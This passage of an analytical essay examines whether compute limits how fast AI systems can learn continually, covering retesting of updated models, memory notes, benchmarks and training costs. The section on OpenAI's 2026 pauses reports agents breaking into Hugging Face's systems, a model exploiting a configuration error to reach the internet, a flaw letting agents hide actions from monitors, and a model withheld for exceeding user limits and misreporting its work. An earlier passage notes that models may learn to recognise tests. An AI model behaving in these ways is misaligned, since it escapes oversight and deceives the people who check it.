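In 2023, self-driving cars looked like strong evidence for Sanders's view. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had worked on them for 14 years without matching human drivers, according to his paper with Allyn-Feuer. Uber and Lyft had given up their programmes, and the industry had spent about 100 billion dollars.

The example is out of date, because Waymo now sells rides with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for this in a footnote, where they wrote that commercial success within the decade would not surprise them. Driverless taxis are therefore evidence against the idea that machines cannot learn such a task from slow and expensive feedback. They still give some support to the claim that learning it takes a long time, since Waymo needed many years for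 something that a teenager picks up in a few dozen hours.

That comparison overstates how quickly the teenager learns, because it leaves out the roughly sixteen years they have already spent learning to recognise objects and guess what other people are about to do. Waymo's engineers also spent part of their time inventing methods, developing sensors and obtaining permits, so we can't use the example to work out how long the learning loop alone would take with the methods of 2026. Once the software can drive, the company can copy it into other cars, so they don't each have to learn from the start as teenagers do.

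### Can practice happen inside a data centre?

Tom Reed goes further than Sanders in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He argues that getting good at solving problems requires a source of problems, and that the only source is laborious, sequential interaction with the real world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In Reed's view, AI systems that improve one another in an isolated data centre would keep getting better at their own tests but fail in the real world.

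Even if future systems can learn from much less data, Reed argues that most valuable tasks have no relevant data at all. The internet is full of advice on negotiating and running a company, but it contains few step-by-step records of anyone doing so. Training on such material is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Software is the exception because the text of a program is the actual product of the work, and AI has advanced fastest there.

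Reed thinks simulated practice would not fill the gap, because a simulator needs an accurate way to judge success. He reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair software. Judging success is even harder in business, because whether a product is good depends on what millions of customers will choose. That information does not exist until they choose, so even an extremely intelligent simulator would not have it.

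Reed admits that part of this is a guess, and the argument conflates two claims. AI systems plausibly need data from real use for many jobs, but it doesn't follow that they have to collect it slowly. If a thousand shops use the same sales assistant, its developer receives a thousand days of experience every day, and some forecasters think a determined effort could gather much of the missing data within months. Time becomes a hard limit only where each attempt depends on the outcome of the last and that outcome is slow to arrive. This is true of election campaigns and drug trials, but mostly not of sales conversations.

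When outcomes take a long time to appear, people have to wait for them too. A new manager may need a year to find out whether a pricing decision was right, and so would an AI system in the same position. The arguments of Sanders and Reed therefore weaken premise 3, by giving a reason why more chips would not speed up some kinds of adaptation, but they give little support to premise 4, because the same reason applies to people.

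### Why changed weights need new tests

Even if a developer has the experience it needs and trains on it in an afternoon, the new model may still have to wait for testing, because the test results for the old weights don't apply to it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, that keeps learning from its users after release. Before release, it refuses to write malicious software. Then security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns more about attacks. Other users complain when it refuses a request. Most of them are honest, so CodeBot learns that giving in tends to satisfy people, and it refuses less often. After six months, the earlier tests of what it could do and what it would refuse no longer describe the current model, though nobody has attacked it.

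The reasoning behind the CodeBot thought experiment applies generally, because a model's safety training sits in the same weights as its other abilities and no barrier protects it when those weights change. A change can also make documents out of date, such as the model card (the developer's published description of a model's abilities and limits) and outside auditors' findings. If the model causes harm, investigators have to find out whether the fault came from the original training or from something it learned later. Continuous testing doesn't fully solve these problems, since a model that learns from everything it sees may learn to recognise tests and behave better in them.

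A small update may still need a large test. In one sequence of experiments, *In-Cell Learning* wrote six sets of new material into a model and measured its performance on four general test suites. By the end, three of the four scores had fallen by 3.0 to 4.7 percentage points and the fourth by 13.7. A tester who checked only whether the model knew the new material would have missed these drops.

*In-Cell Learning* proposes an update method meant to reduce the damage to certification. Many developers compress a model by rounding each weight to one of sixteen levels, which discards the finer detail. The method stores new knowledge only in that discarded range. Rounding the weights again restores the originally released file, bit for bit, so an operator can undo any update and return to the model that the testers approved. *In-Cell Learning* does not claim that the old test results hold for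 the updated model, which behaves differently from the released one.

The paper's experiments do not test its claim that lost certification matters more than chip time. They measure how much a model can store and what it forgets, but not the cost of recertifying one. The claim is plausible for a hospital or a medical device maker, where an outside body may have to approve the product. It is less obvious for a coding assistant whose users will tolerate occasional poor performance.

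Compute explains less of the time an update takes as updates get smaller and more frequent. If training takes three months and testing two weeks, faster testing hardly shortens the cycle. If training takes an hour and testing still takes two weeks, testing accounts for almost the whole wait, and a developer updating its model daily would have about fourteen versions in testing at any time.

More compute can speed up automatic testing, because a developer can run thousands of tests in parallel, but specialists still need time to think when they look for new kinds of misuse, and customers still have to check that their own software works with the new model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring new tests only when a model has drifted more than a set distance from its tested state, or separating the parts that carry safety behaviour from the parts that learn. It does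 not describe either proposal as fully developed.

People avoid the delay for testing largely because institutions treat them differently. Nobody re-examines a surgeon after every operation, although she learns something from each one. That is reasonable, because a surgeon rarely loses old skills by learning a new one, and her mistakes affect only her own patients. A change to a widely used model reaches millions of people at once. The delay is therefore partly a choice about acceptable risk, and a less cautious developer could shorten it without more compute.

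### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's experience in the summer and autumn of 2026 shows how long safety work can delay a developer with ample compute. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. On 7 August, the company concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the level at which its own rules require the strictest safeguards.

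According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, so that it could secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. When the announcement was published, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other Astra jobs were waiting to move to safer systems. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

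In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI cut the training systems off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data.

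Together the two pauses lasted 25 days. They are unusually clear evidence against premise 3, because OpenAI had the chips and chose not to use them for this work. More compute would not have made the incidents less worrying. Compute still mattered to how quickly the company could make its systems safe, because some of the security testing was done by agents, which need chips. The new monitoring also takes an estimated 20% of the inference compute it covers, which leaves less for everything else.

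In late September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within the limits users had set or at telling them what kind of work it had done. This delayed a release, not a training run. GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers who had been waiting for an update in October therefore got one in November.

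The decision and the pauses may help explain why the lag was 57 days longer for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. Even if both pauses delayed the model by their full length, they would account for less than half of the difference. The rest could come from the work that followed the rejection of GPT-6.1, other technical problems or a different schedule.

These interruptions were responses to serious incidents, so they are weak evidence of how long testing takes in an ordinary cycle. Anthropic had to fit any testing of the finished Claude Fable 5.1 into that model's two-month lag. But interruptions may well recur. On 22 October the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected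 its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

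## Adapting without changing the model's weights

A system that improves without changes to its weights doesn't have to wait for a training run. New notes or instructions can change its behaviour as much as new weights can, so a cautious firm would still test them, but it could use them the same day. According to Premise 1, no lasting improvement can be made this way.

In the notation f(x; θ), adapting without training means finding a better x, and software can put almost anything into x.

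### How text can take the place of training

Suppose a customer asks the firm for a 620-euro refund, and the software sends the model the request and the memo. For each token, the network computes numbers that it can use when processing later tokens, and a mechanism called attention sets how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. The memo's words about 500 euros and a second signature influence the answer, so the model asks for the signature. If it doesn't ask and an employee corrects it, the correction becomes part of the input and influences the rest of the session. Worked examples influence the model's answers in the same way.

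The software has to store the lesson to carry it into the next session. It can prompt the model to write down the information a new session would need, save the output in a file and add the file to the input next time. When the records outgrow the context window, the software needs retrieval. It typically turns each record and each new request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and adds only the records that most closely match the request to the input.

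An agent can also store a procedure as written steps or as a program. For example, a program can compare every refund with the 500-euro limit, so the model doesn't have to apply the rule itself. Lastly, a system can rewrite its own instructions after failures. A model examines the failed attempts and proposes a new prompt, and the system keeps the new prompt if it scores better on test cases.

| Method | What persists | For how long | Who benefits |
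|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and corrections in the input | The text of the session | Until the session ends or the software trims the text | That session |
| Notes in a file | Short written lessons | Until someone deletes or rewrites them | Every session that loads the file, often those of one user or team |
| Retrieval | Records of past work | As long as the store exists, though a record helps only when the search finds it | Everyone with access to the store |
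| Stored procedures and code | Written steps or a working program | Until the task changes | Every agent that shares the library |
| Rewritten prompts | Standing instructions | Until the next rewrite | Every copy that runs with the prompt |

The firm can give a new note to a thousand copies of its agent at once, while copies that work for other firms never receive it. An agent that writes down the refund rule after its first mistake and follows it the next week has improved lastingly through experience. Premise 1 is therefore false as a general statement, but it could still be true of most of what a job requires.

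### What it costs to read the record again

The model has to process stored text each time it uses that text. Attention normally compares each token with all the tokens before it, so an input of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons in each attention layer. That is 2 million comparisons for a 2,000-token note and 20 billion for a 200,000-token record. The model also keeps numbers from each token for later tokens to use, and the memory this takes grows in proportion to the length of the input.

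Suppliers can keep these numbers and reuse them, which engineers call caching. Suppose an agent needs a 200,000-token record of a job 50 times a day, or 10 million tokens in all. Prices differ widely between models, so assume round figures of 5 dollars per million input tokens, a quarter more than that to put text into the cache, and a tenth of it to reuse cached text. Leaving aside the model's answers, the daily cost is

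without caching: 50 × 0.2 × $5 = $50

with caching: 0.2 × $6.25 + 49 × 0.2 × $0.50 = $6.15

Over 250 working days, this comes to $12,500 without caching or about $1,540 with it. The saving depends on using the cache often enough that it doesn't expire. If it expired before every reading, the cost would be $62.50 a day, compared with $50 without caching. New entries also have to go at the end of the record, because the cached numbers for each token depend on all the text before it, and an edit on the first page makes the rest of the cache useless.

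A 2,000-token summary of the same job would cost 50 cents a day even without caching. The firm would save a lot of money by condensing its records, provided the summary kept what the agent needed.

### The case that notes are enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on an online forum, argues that notes and long inputs can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that stay in its input permanently, and detailed documentation that it can look up when necessary. The essay illustrates how far this could go with a context window of a million tokens, of which a task takes up half. If the agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half lasts

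500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By the time the memory space fills up, the developer may have released a better model that inherits the memories and compresses them. The essay describes its numbers as made up and close to a worst case, since most memories could just point to a document. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. Anthropic has averaged 74 days between Opus releases, and if the space only had to last that long, it would have room for about 6,750 tokens a day.

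The essay distinguishes having the right information, which notes provide, from being more intelligent, which comes with the next model. If this is right, development cycles limit how fast an agent's general ability grows, but not how fast it learns a particular company's procedures. Notes also keep private information out of the weights, so a firm can move it to another model without training anything.

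Current models write and use such notes rather badly, which the author attributes to the difficulty of guessing what a fresh copy will already know. Developers could train this ability directly. A model would finish a task and write notes, and a fresh copy would use them to attempt further tasks. The score would depend on both results, with a penalty for long notes.

The essay leaves out the cost of reading stored memories. At the cached price assumed above, 500,000 tokens of memories add 25 cents to every model call, and an agent may make dozens of calls in one task. This is affordable for a lawyer's assistant but probably not for an agent that answers questions about parcel deliveries.

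### How much agents gain from their own history

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tests whether agents improve over a series of related jobs in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and can make up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The database has obscure column names and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars, so an agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

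To separate learning from existing ability, the researchers ran each agent with and without its history:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%, meaning that it achieved a quarter of the improvement still possible. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 25.4% just by keeping the whole history in its input. The same model reached 18.2% with a notepad that it had to maintain itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the plain history, at $18.40 per run, and 8.6% with ACE, a method that maintains a "playbook" of lessons, at $62.80.

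The gains varied a lot between fields. Agents clearly learned to forecast sales, but they learned almost nothing from a series of epidemiological studies, where they had to separate real effects from misleading correlations across several data sets. They also tended to stick to early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them. The models tested date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

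A larger context window would not necessarily help. *CL-bench* (2026), a separate benchmark, gives models expert-written material that is unavailable online or very obscure. Without the material, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of 1,000 sampled tasks, so models must learn from the text to succeed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve methods of improving this learning, but they added little to supplying the full text. The texts already fit easily in a million-token window, since they average 10,400 tokens, or about 1% of it.

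Lessons can also conflict. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash agents on series of tasks whose requirements changed without warning. In one series, the first 50 requests lacked necessary details, so the agent had to ask the user. The next 50 were complete, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. A method that rewrites the agent's prompt raised success on incomplete requests from 53.8% to 69.3%, but after the complete requests, success on incomplete ones fell back to 56.3%. Retrieving stored lessons had a similar problem, because the two kinds of request looked alike and the search returned lessons from the wrong kind.

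The three methods that Chen and colleagues tested left the agents only 1.4 to 3.7 percentage points better than at the start, averaged over four such series. A new employee would probably have learned when to ask a question after handling a hundred requests, although the experiment did not include people.

### Errors that build up in notes

Condensing a model's experience into notes saves money, but updating the notes repeatedly can make the model perform worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions, updating its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

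Choosing puzzles that a model has already solved can exaggerate any later drop in accuracy. A larger set of 33 puzzles, each solved by GPT-5.4 in at least one of ten attempts, is more reliable. Average accuracy on this set was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of note-writing and 38.5% after ten rounds.

The damage occurs when the model merges lessons from unrelated tasks or drops the conditions under which a lesson applies. For example, "refunds above 500 euros need a second signature" might become "refunds need a second signature", and the next rewrite would start from the wrong version.

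More capable agents that managed their own memory also declined. In a longer test, GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%, so memory still helped at the end. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished at 18%, ten points below its score without memory. All four agents that Zhang and colleagues tested were past their peak by step 400. The fifty days in *Prosaic Continual Learning* amount to 500 tasks, slightly longer than this test.

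The remedy is to keep the original records and condense them rarely. Agents that could choose between keeping and condensing mostly kept their records, and they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to condense. Plain history also did well in Asawa and colleagues' experiment. But long records take more compute to read, and they eventually outgrow any context window.

Agents can forget more when they rewrite more than their notes. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) studied programming agents that modify their own harness, the software around the model, including its prompts and tools. After adapting to one set of programming tasks, SWT-Bench, the agents could solve almost none of the tasks in another, SWE-bench. Catastrophic forgetting can therefore happen without any change to the weights.

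### Prompts compared with training

*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to prevent this kind of overwriting. The method, EFRE (evolving functional repertoires), keeps several prompts, called functions, each for a particular kind of work. When the model makes mistakes on new material, EFRE proposes a revision of the current function. The revision must improve results on the new material and keep at least 90% of the function's score on up to 20 earlier examples. If the revision fails the check on earlier examples, EFRE tries to revise another function, and if none fits, it creates a new one. For each request, a model reads the list of functions and picks one.

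The researchers taught Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use software tools, then to answer questions about financial reports, and then to answer biology questions. They then tested it on all three. Before learning any of them, it averaged about 37%.

| Method | How it learns | Final accuracy | Cost of learning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFRE | Revises several prompts | 58.75% | $13.60 | 3.9 hours |
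| EFRE with GPT-5.6 Luna as reviser | Revises several prompts | 63.10% | $18.64 | 4.9 hours |
| GEPA | Revises one prompt | 40.58% | $23.52 | 3.7 hours |
| ACE | Maintains a playbook | 42.12% | $46.48 | 7.1 hours |
| SDPO | Trains weights on the model's own answers, improved by feedback | 58.74% | $100.80 | 13.0 hours |
| SDFT | Trains weights on the model's own answers, guided by demonstrations | 58.09% | $81.20 | 10.5 hours |
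| GRPO | Trains weights by reinforcement learning | 55.60% | $151.20 | 19.5 hours |

EFRE was as accurate as the best weight-based method, at less than a seventh of the cost and in under a third of the time. The paper's headline 7.5-point lead over GRPO comes from the version in which a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, revises the prompts. GRPO had no such help, so the fairer comparison uses EFRE's ordinary version, which leads GRPO by about three points and is level with SDPO.

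Forgetting affected both approaches. GEPA's accuracy on financial questions fell from 53% to 28% after the model switched to biology, and GRPO's accuracy with software tools fell from 68% to 51%. EFRE lost about two points on financial questions and one on tools.

The costs leave out input-token charges for methods that used an outside model, though this doesn't affect ordinary EFRE, which ran entirely on the researchers' own chips. They also leave out the cost of handling requests after the learning is done. EFRE has to process its list of functions again for every request, while a model with trained weights needs no extra text. If this added a tenth of a cent per request, EFRE's saving over SDPO would be gone after about 87,000 requests. A large shop could send that many in a week, though a small office might never reach that number.

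A firm that changes models every few months can also reuse text with each new model, which it can't do with an adapter trained for the old one. Qwen3-8B scored 65.0% with functions that GPT-5.6 Luna had learned, slightly more than with those it had learned itself with Luna's help. Qwen's functions also worked well in Luna.

On the six fields of Continual Learning Bench, Luna's average score was 36.3 with EFRE and 22.2 with the plain history. This score measures performance against a fixed reference, not the gain from learning. The plain history was a strong baseline in Asawa and colleagues' comparison, but EFRE's higher score shows that it is not the upper limit on what text can achieve.

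### Skill that resists being written down

One commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* doubts that better notes would be enough. The commenter argues that a model can learn the rules of chess from its input, but can't learn to play like the best people from a collection of games in its input. Some professional skills may be similar, such as fluency in a new theory, which people gain by working with the theory rather than looking it up. The author replied that Claude can learn an invented game to some extent, and could improve by recording its mistakes and the reasons for them.

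According to the same commenter, the main obstacle is the lack of a method for encoding a difficult new skill in the numbers that attention computes from the input, rather than a lack of storage. These numbers already act rather like temporary weights. By a rough estimate, ten dollars' worth of chip time would be enough to generate a million tokens while reading 85 gigabytes of them for each token.

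*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested something close to this disagreement with coloured-grid puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a rule from examples. An agent worked through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule came back several times after a gap, always with a new grid. Wrong answers and examples added to the agent's penalty, and the researchers measured how much lower this penalty was than for the same agent without memory. They then tested the agent with memory on new puzzles using the 25 old rules and on 100 puzzles with rules it had never seen.

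The small model Qwen3.5-9B saved nothing on either test when it used its own notes. Software that only stored the examples it had bought saved 37% on the old rules. Software that stored a tested program for each rule saved 65% on those rules, and 81% with the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. None of these methods saved a measurable amount on unfamiliar rules.

Some of the failures came more from the harness than from the use of written notes. GLM had written down a rule for every kind of puzzle, but its harness displayed only six notes, which it selected before identifying the puzzle. GLM received the right note on 40 of 154 occasions. When the researchers told GLM to write, test and reuse programs, its saving on old rules rose to 74%.

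They also trained an adapter for Qwen to imitate GLM. The adapter saved 57% on old rules and 29% on unfamiliar ones. Training raised the number of unfamiliar puzzles Qwen solved from 18 to between 47 and 52 out of 100. Part of the improvement came from learning to operate the harness, since the untrained model solved 31 puzzles in a simpler setup. Giving Qwen GLM's notes and programs instead saved 34% on old rules and nothing measurable on unfamiliar ones. Qwen could therefore acquire a general skill from GLM through changes to its weights but not through text.

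This is the best evidence for premise 1, but it is narrow. Most of the runs used small models, which may be poor at using notes, and the puzzles came from the easiest of the benchmark's three sets. The successful training also needed a stronger model to imitate, which a firm teaching its agent an unusual job will rarely have.

### Which parts of a job need new weights

For rules, facts and routines that recur, the experiments favour using notes. Stored programs and well-checked prompts worked, and prompts matched training at a fraction of the cost. The firm with the refund memo doesn't need a new model, but it needs software that finds the right note at the right moment, and it should keep the original memo.

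The case for training is stronger when an agent has to improve at problems it has not seen before. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares prompt-based methods with several kinds of training and similarly finds that some changes in an agent's surroundings require new weights, while text from outside the model is enough for others. Methods that compress the input made models more efficient but not much better at learning new tasks.

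A system can update both its harness and its weights. *HERD* (2026) does this on the grounds that a limited context can't hold everything but few individual examples justify training. It lost 6.3 points on a test of general ability, while most of the methods that updated only the weights lost 20 to 25.5.

How far premise 1 holds depends on the job. An agent that processes refunds can do much of its adapting with a memo and a small program, whereas one that negotiates with suppliers may depend much more on skill that nobody has managed to write down. None of these experiments followed an agent through months of real work, so the proportion of ordinary jobs of each kind is still a matter of judgement.

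## What learning in real time would cost in compute

An agent that negotiates with suppliers may need a skill it can't learn from notes. To learn that skill on the job, it would have to update its weights while in use (real-time weight learning). If this takes more compute than anyone can provide, compute would explain why weights change only in development cycles. The amount of compute needed depends mostly on how many times the model trains on its experience and on whether each user gets separate weights.

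### The cost of a token

When a model reads a token, it multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a sum. That is two operations per weight, so a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP per token. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and for those models N counts only the active weights. The estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which matter mainly for long inputs.

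Training starts with the same prediction, which takes 2N. The algorithm then works backwards through the network from the error. In each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights, so that it can adjust them, and on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer below. Each of these calculations takes about 2N over the whole network, so the total is about 6N. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses the same figures, 6N per token for training and 2N for inference.

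A developer that trains only an adapter still has to pass the error back through the frozen layers, but doesn't have to calculate changes to their weights. This cuts the arithmetic by only about a third, from 6N operations per token to about 4N, plus a little for the adapter itself. The saving in memory is far larger.

This estimate is for a model with 50 billion active weights and an H100 at 40% utilisation, which sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

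| Task | FLOP per token | FLOP for a million tokens | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2N = 1 × 10¹¹ | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 4 minutes |
| Training an adapter | 4N = 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 8 minutes |
| Training all active weights | 6N = 3 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 12 minutes |

A million tokens is roughly six novels' worth of text. Training on that much costs about 40 cents if a chip rents for 2 dollars an hour.

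For a service with a billion users who each produce 10,000 tokens a day, the daily cost is

10⁹ × 10⁴ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This adds up to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after 167 days, as much as the large training run in the earlier example. It would need about 87,000 chips running around the clock, fewer than half of the 200,000 in that example. A leading developer could afford this. But if each user produced a million tokens a day, as someone with several coding agents might, the service would use as much compute as the large run in under two days and need 8.7 million chips.

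The service already uses 2N operations per token to answer its users. If training could reuse that work, learning from every token would triple the total compute. Updating only the upper layers takes less, because the error doesn't have to pass back through the lower ones. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, had several open models update part of the last quarter of their layers after every 128 tokens. This took 1.34 to 1.49 times as long as reading the same text without updates.

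### Why one pass is rarely enough

These figures assume the model trains on each token once, which often teaches it very little. When Saka trained a model with four billion weights on a new fact in a single step, the model recalled the fact only about 3% of the time. After twenty passes, it always completed the original sentence but answered only half of the rephrased questions.

Models also learn better from varied practice material, which they can write themselves. If a model has D tokens of experience, writes p times as much practice text and goes over everything e times, the cost is

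6N · e · (1 + p) · D + 2N · p · D

The last term is the compute needed to write the practice text. With a million tokens of experience, four million tokens of practice and ten passes, the total is 1.54 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 51 times the compute for a single pass, or almost 11 hours on one chip. For the billion users with 10,000 tokens a day, this would equal a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP about every three days.

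Reinforcement learning multiplies the cost in another way, because the model has to produce the attempts it learns from. Each token of an attempt costs 2N to generate and 6N to train on, so k attempts of T tokens cost

8N · k · T

Sixteen attempts at a 100,000-token task take 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is 64 times the compute needed to generate the answer once. At 10% utilisation, which is plausible for reinforcement learning, one chip would need an hour and 47 minutes, and the sixteen attempts may produce only a single update. The negotiating agent would also need a supplier willing to go through the same negotiation sixteen times, or a good simulation of one.

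A system can save compute by choosing what to train on, because most of a working day's text contains nothing worth learning. If only 1% of the tokens need the fiftyfold treatment, the total compute is about half that of a single pass over everything. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which the model selects the relevant passages of a long input and trains only on those. On a model with four billion weights, selecting passages made the method slow for shorter inputs, but for long ones it used less compute than comparable methods.

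### Private weights on shared chips

FLOP counts leave out the time it takes to move weights. Before a chip can generate a token, it has to fetch the active weights from memory. At two bytes each, 50 billion weights take up 100 gigabytes. A chip that reads 3 terabytes per second takes 33 milliseconds to fetch them, while the arithmetic for one token takes about a tenth of a millisecond at full speed. Suppliers therefore process many users' requests in a batch. The chip fetches the weights once for the whole batch, so a hundred users can each get a token in little more time than one user would alone.

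Batching works because these users all share the same weights. If each user had a private version, the chip would have to fetch a hundred versions in turn, and generating a token could take up to a hundred times as much chip time. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on an online forum, predicts that any method that stores what it learns in the weights will face this problem.

Private copies also take up a lot of storage. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, and an adapter with 0.1% as many weights takes up 2 gigabytes. Adapters for a billion users would take up 2 exabytes, or about 100,000 disks of 20 terabytes each, which a large cloud company could provide. A billion full copies would take up a thousand times as much.

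With adapters, the chip can still fetch the base weights once for the whole batch, but it must also fetch each user's adapter. If every token uses the whole adapter, fifty users' adapters amount to 100 gigabytes, as much as the active base weights, so a batch of fifty would need twice as much fetching as before. Smaller adapters reduce the fetching but can store less. Long inputs also add to the fetching, because attention keeps separate numbers for each user's text. By the rough estimate in the discussion of *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a million tokens of input take up 85 gigabytes, about forty times as much as one adapter. The adapter also stays the same size however much text the model learns from.

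Training a model takes more memory than running it. Adam, a common optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes), keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. Each average typically takes four bytes, a precise copy of the weight takes another four, and the working weight and its gradient take two each. At 16 bytes per trained weight, the trillion-weight model needs 16 terabytes and the adapter needs 16 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results used in the backward pass. Saka used a simpler optimiser without running averages but still had to keep precise copies of the weights for most of the models, because rounding would have erased very small updates.

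An AI supplier can train adapters one after another on the same machines, so it needs this extra memory only for those being trained. It can avoid private weights altogether by pooling all users' experience into one shared update, as Cursor does for its Tab model. Pooling suits skills that all users need, but a firm would hardly want its own suppliers' agents to learn its negotiating tactics. Private adapters protect such secrets, though each one is a changed model that may need its own tests.

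### Why new training damages old abilities

Suppose the firm trains its agent on a month of negotiations. The gradient then takes account only of errors on negotiations. Many of the same weights also help the agent to calculate and write code, so an update can make it worse at both. This is how catastrophic forgetting happens. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field, describe the ideal as keeping the total error on all tasks so far low,

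L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + L_k(θ)

when the learner has full data only for the newest task, k.

Small changes to a model's weights can do a lot of damage. Saka wrote thirty facts into a model with four billion weights, one after another, with twenty passes for each. The weights Saka trained moved by less than half a percent, but the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Its score on a general knowledge test did not fall.

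Much of the loss in maths came from how the answers were formatted. In 94 of 200 answers, the model left out the marker that the grading software looks for, and under a more lenient grader the loss was 14 points instead of 38. Hou and colleagues describe similar cases as spurious forgetting, in which the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it properly to the task. Such losses are recoverable, and freezing the lower layers largely prevents them. Fourteen points is still a large loss for learning thirty facts, particularly as the model could answer rephrased questions about only 23% of them at the end.

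### Remedies and their memory costs

The most direct remedy is replay, which means mixing old material into the new. Hou and colleagues report that models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned new collections of text with almost no loss of performance on the old ones when developers replayed a small amount of old text and raised the step size again at the start of the new training. If 5% of the training text is old, replay adds about 5% to the compute needed, and if half is old, replay doubles it. Transformer's claim that developers must retrain a model on everything it has already learned is therefore too strong.

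Replay needs little storage. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) kept 200 text sequences per earlier task. But the developer must have suitable old material, and may not be allowed to keep what customers wrote.

Other methods penalise changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) replaces the error on the new task with

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

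Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer has to store θᵢ* and Fᵢ for every trainable weight. In Ning and colleagues' experiments on models with eight and nine billion weights, this took 6.5 gigabytes of storage per task, so a hundred tasks would take 650 gigabytes.

EWC also protected the models poorly. With a mild penalty, a model still lost an average of about 10% of its score on each task by the end of the series. A penalty strict enough to prevent nearly all of this loss made the model much worse at learning new tasks than with no protection. Ning and colleagues say this is partly because each weight is used for many unrelated concepts, so protecting a weight for one concept also makes the others harder to learn.

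A proposed alternative is to protect features. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, breaks the model's internal activity down into features that mostly stand for one concept each. Training then penalises changes to the features that the new task does not use. The version that keeps no old data stores 197 kilobytes per task, about 33,000 times less than EWC. The saving in memory is more certain than the gain in quality, because on one of the benchmarks this version's lead over EWC with Google's Gemma model was no larger than the variation between runs.

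An operator can remove an adapter, but while it is active, it can affect anything the model does. Saka used adapters to teach models a rule, then tested whether the models could still follow a different rule given in the prompt. Scores fell by one or two points out of 100 with small training steps, and by 18 with steps four times as large. An adapter that learns several tasks in succession can also forget the earlier ones. Giving each task its own adapter avoids this, but the system then has to pick the right one for every request.

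According to Hou and colleagues, models also forget less when they train on their own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, than when they train on outside examples. They still forget some of what they learned, as GRPO's losses in the comparison by Liu and colleagues showed.

A further approach divides the weights into fast ones, which change during use, and slow ones, which preserve older knowledge.

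### Learning while reading a long text

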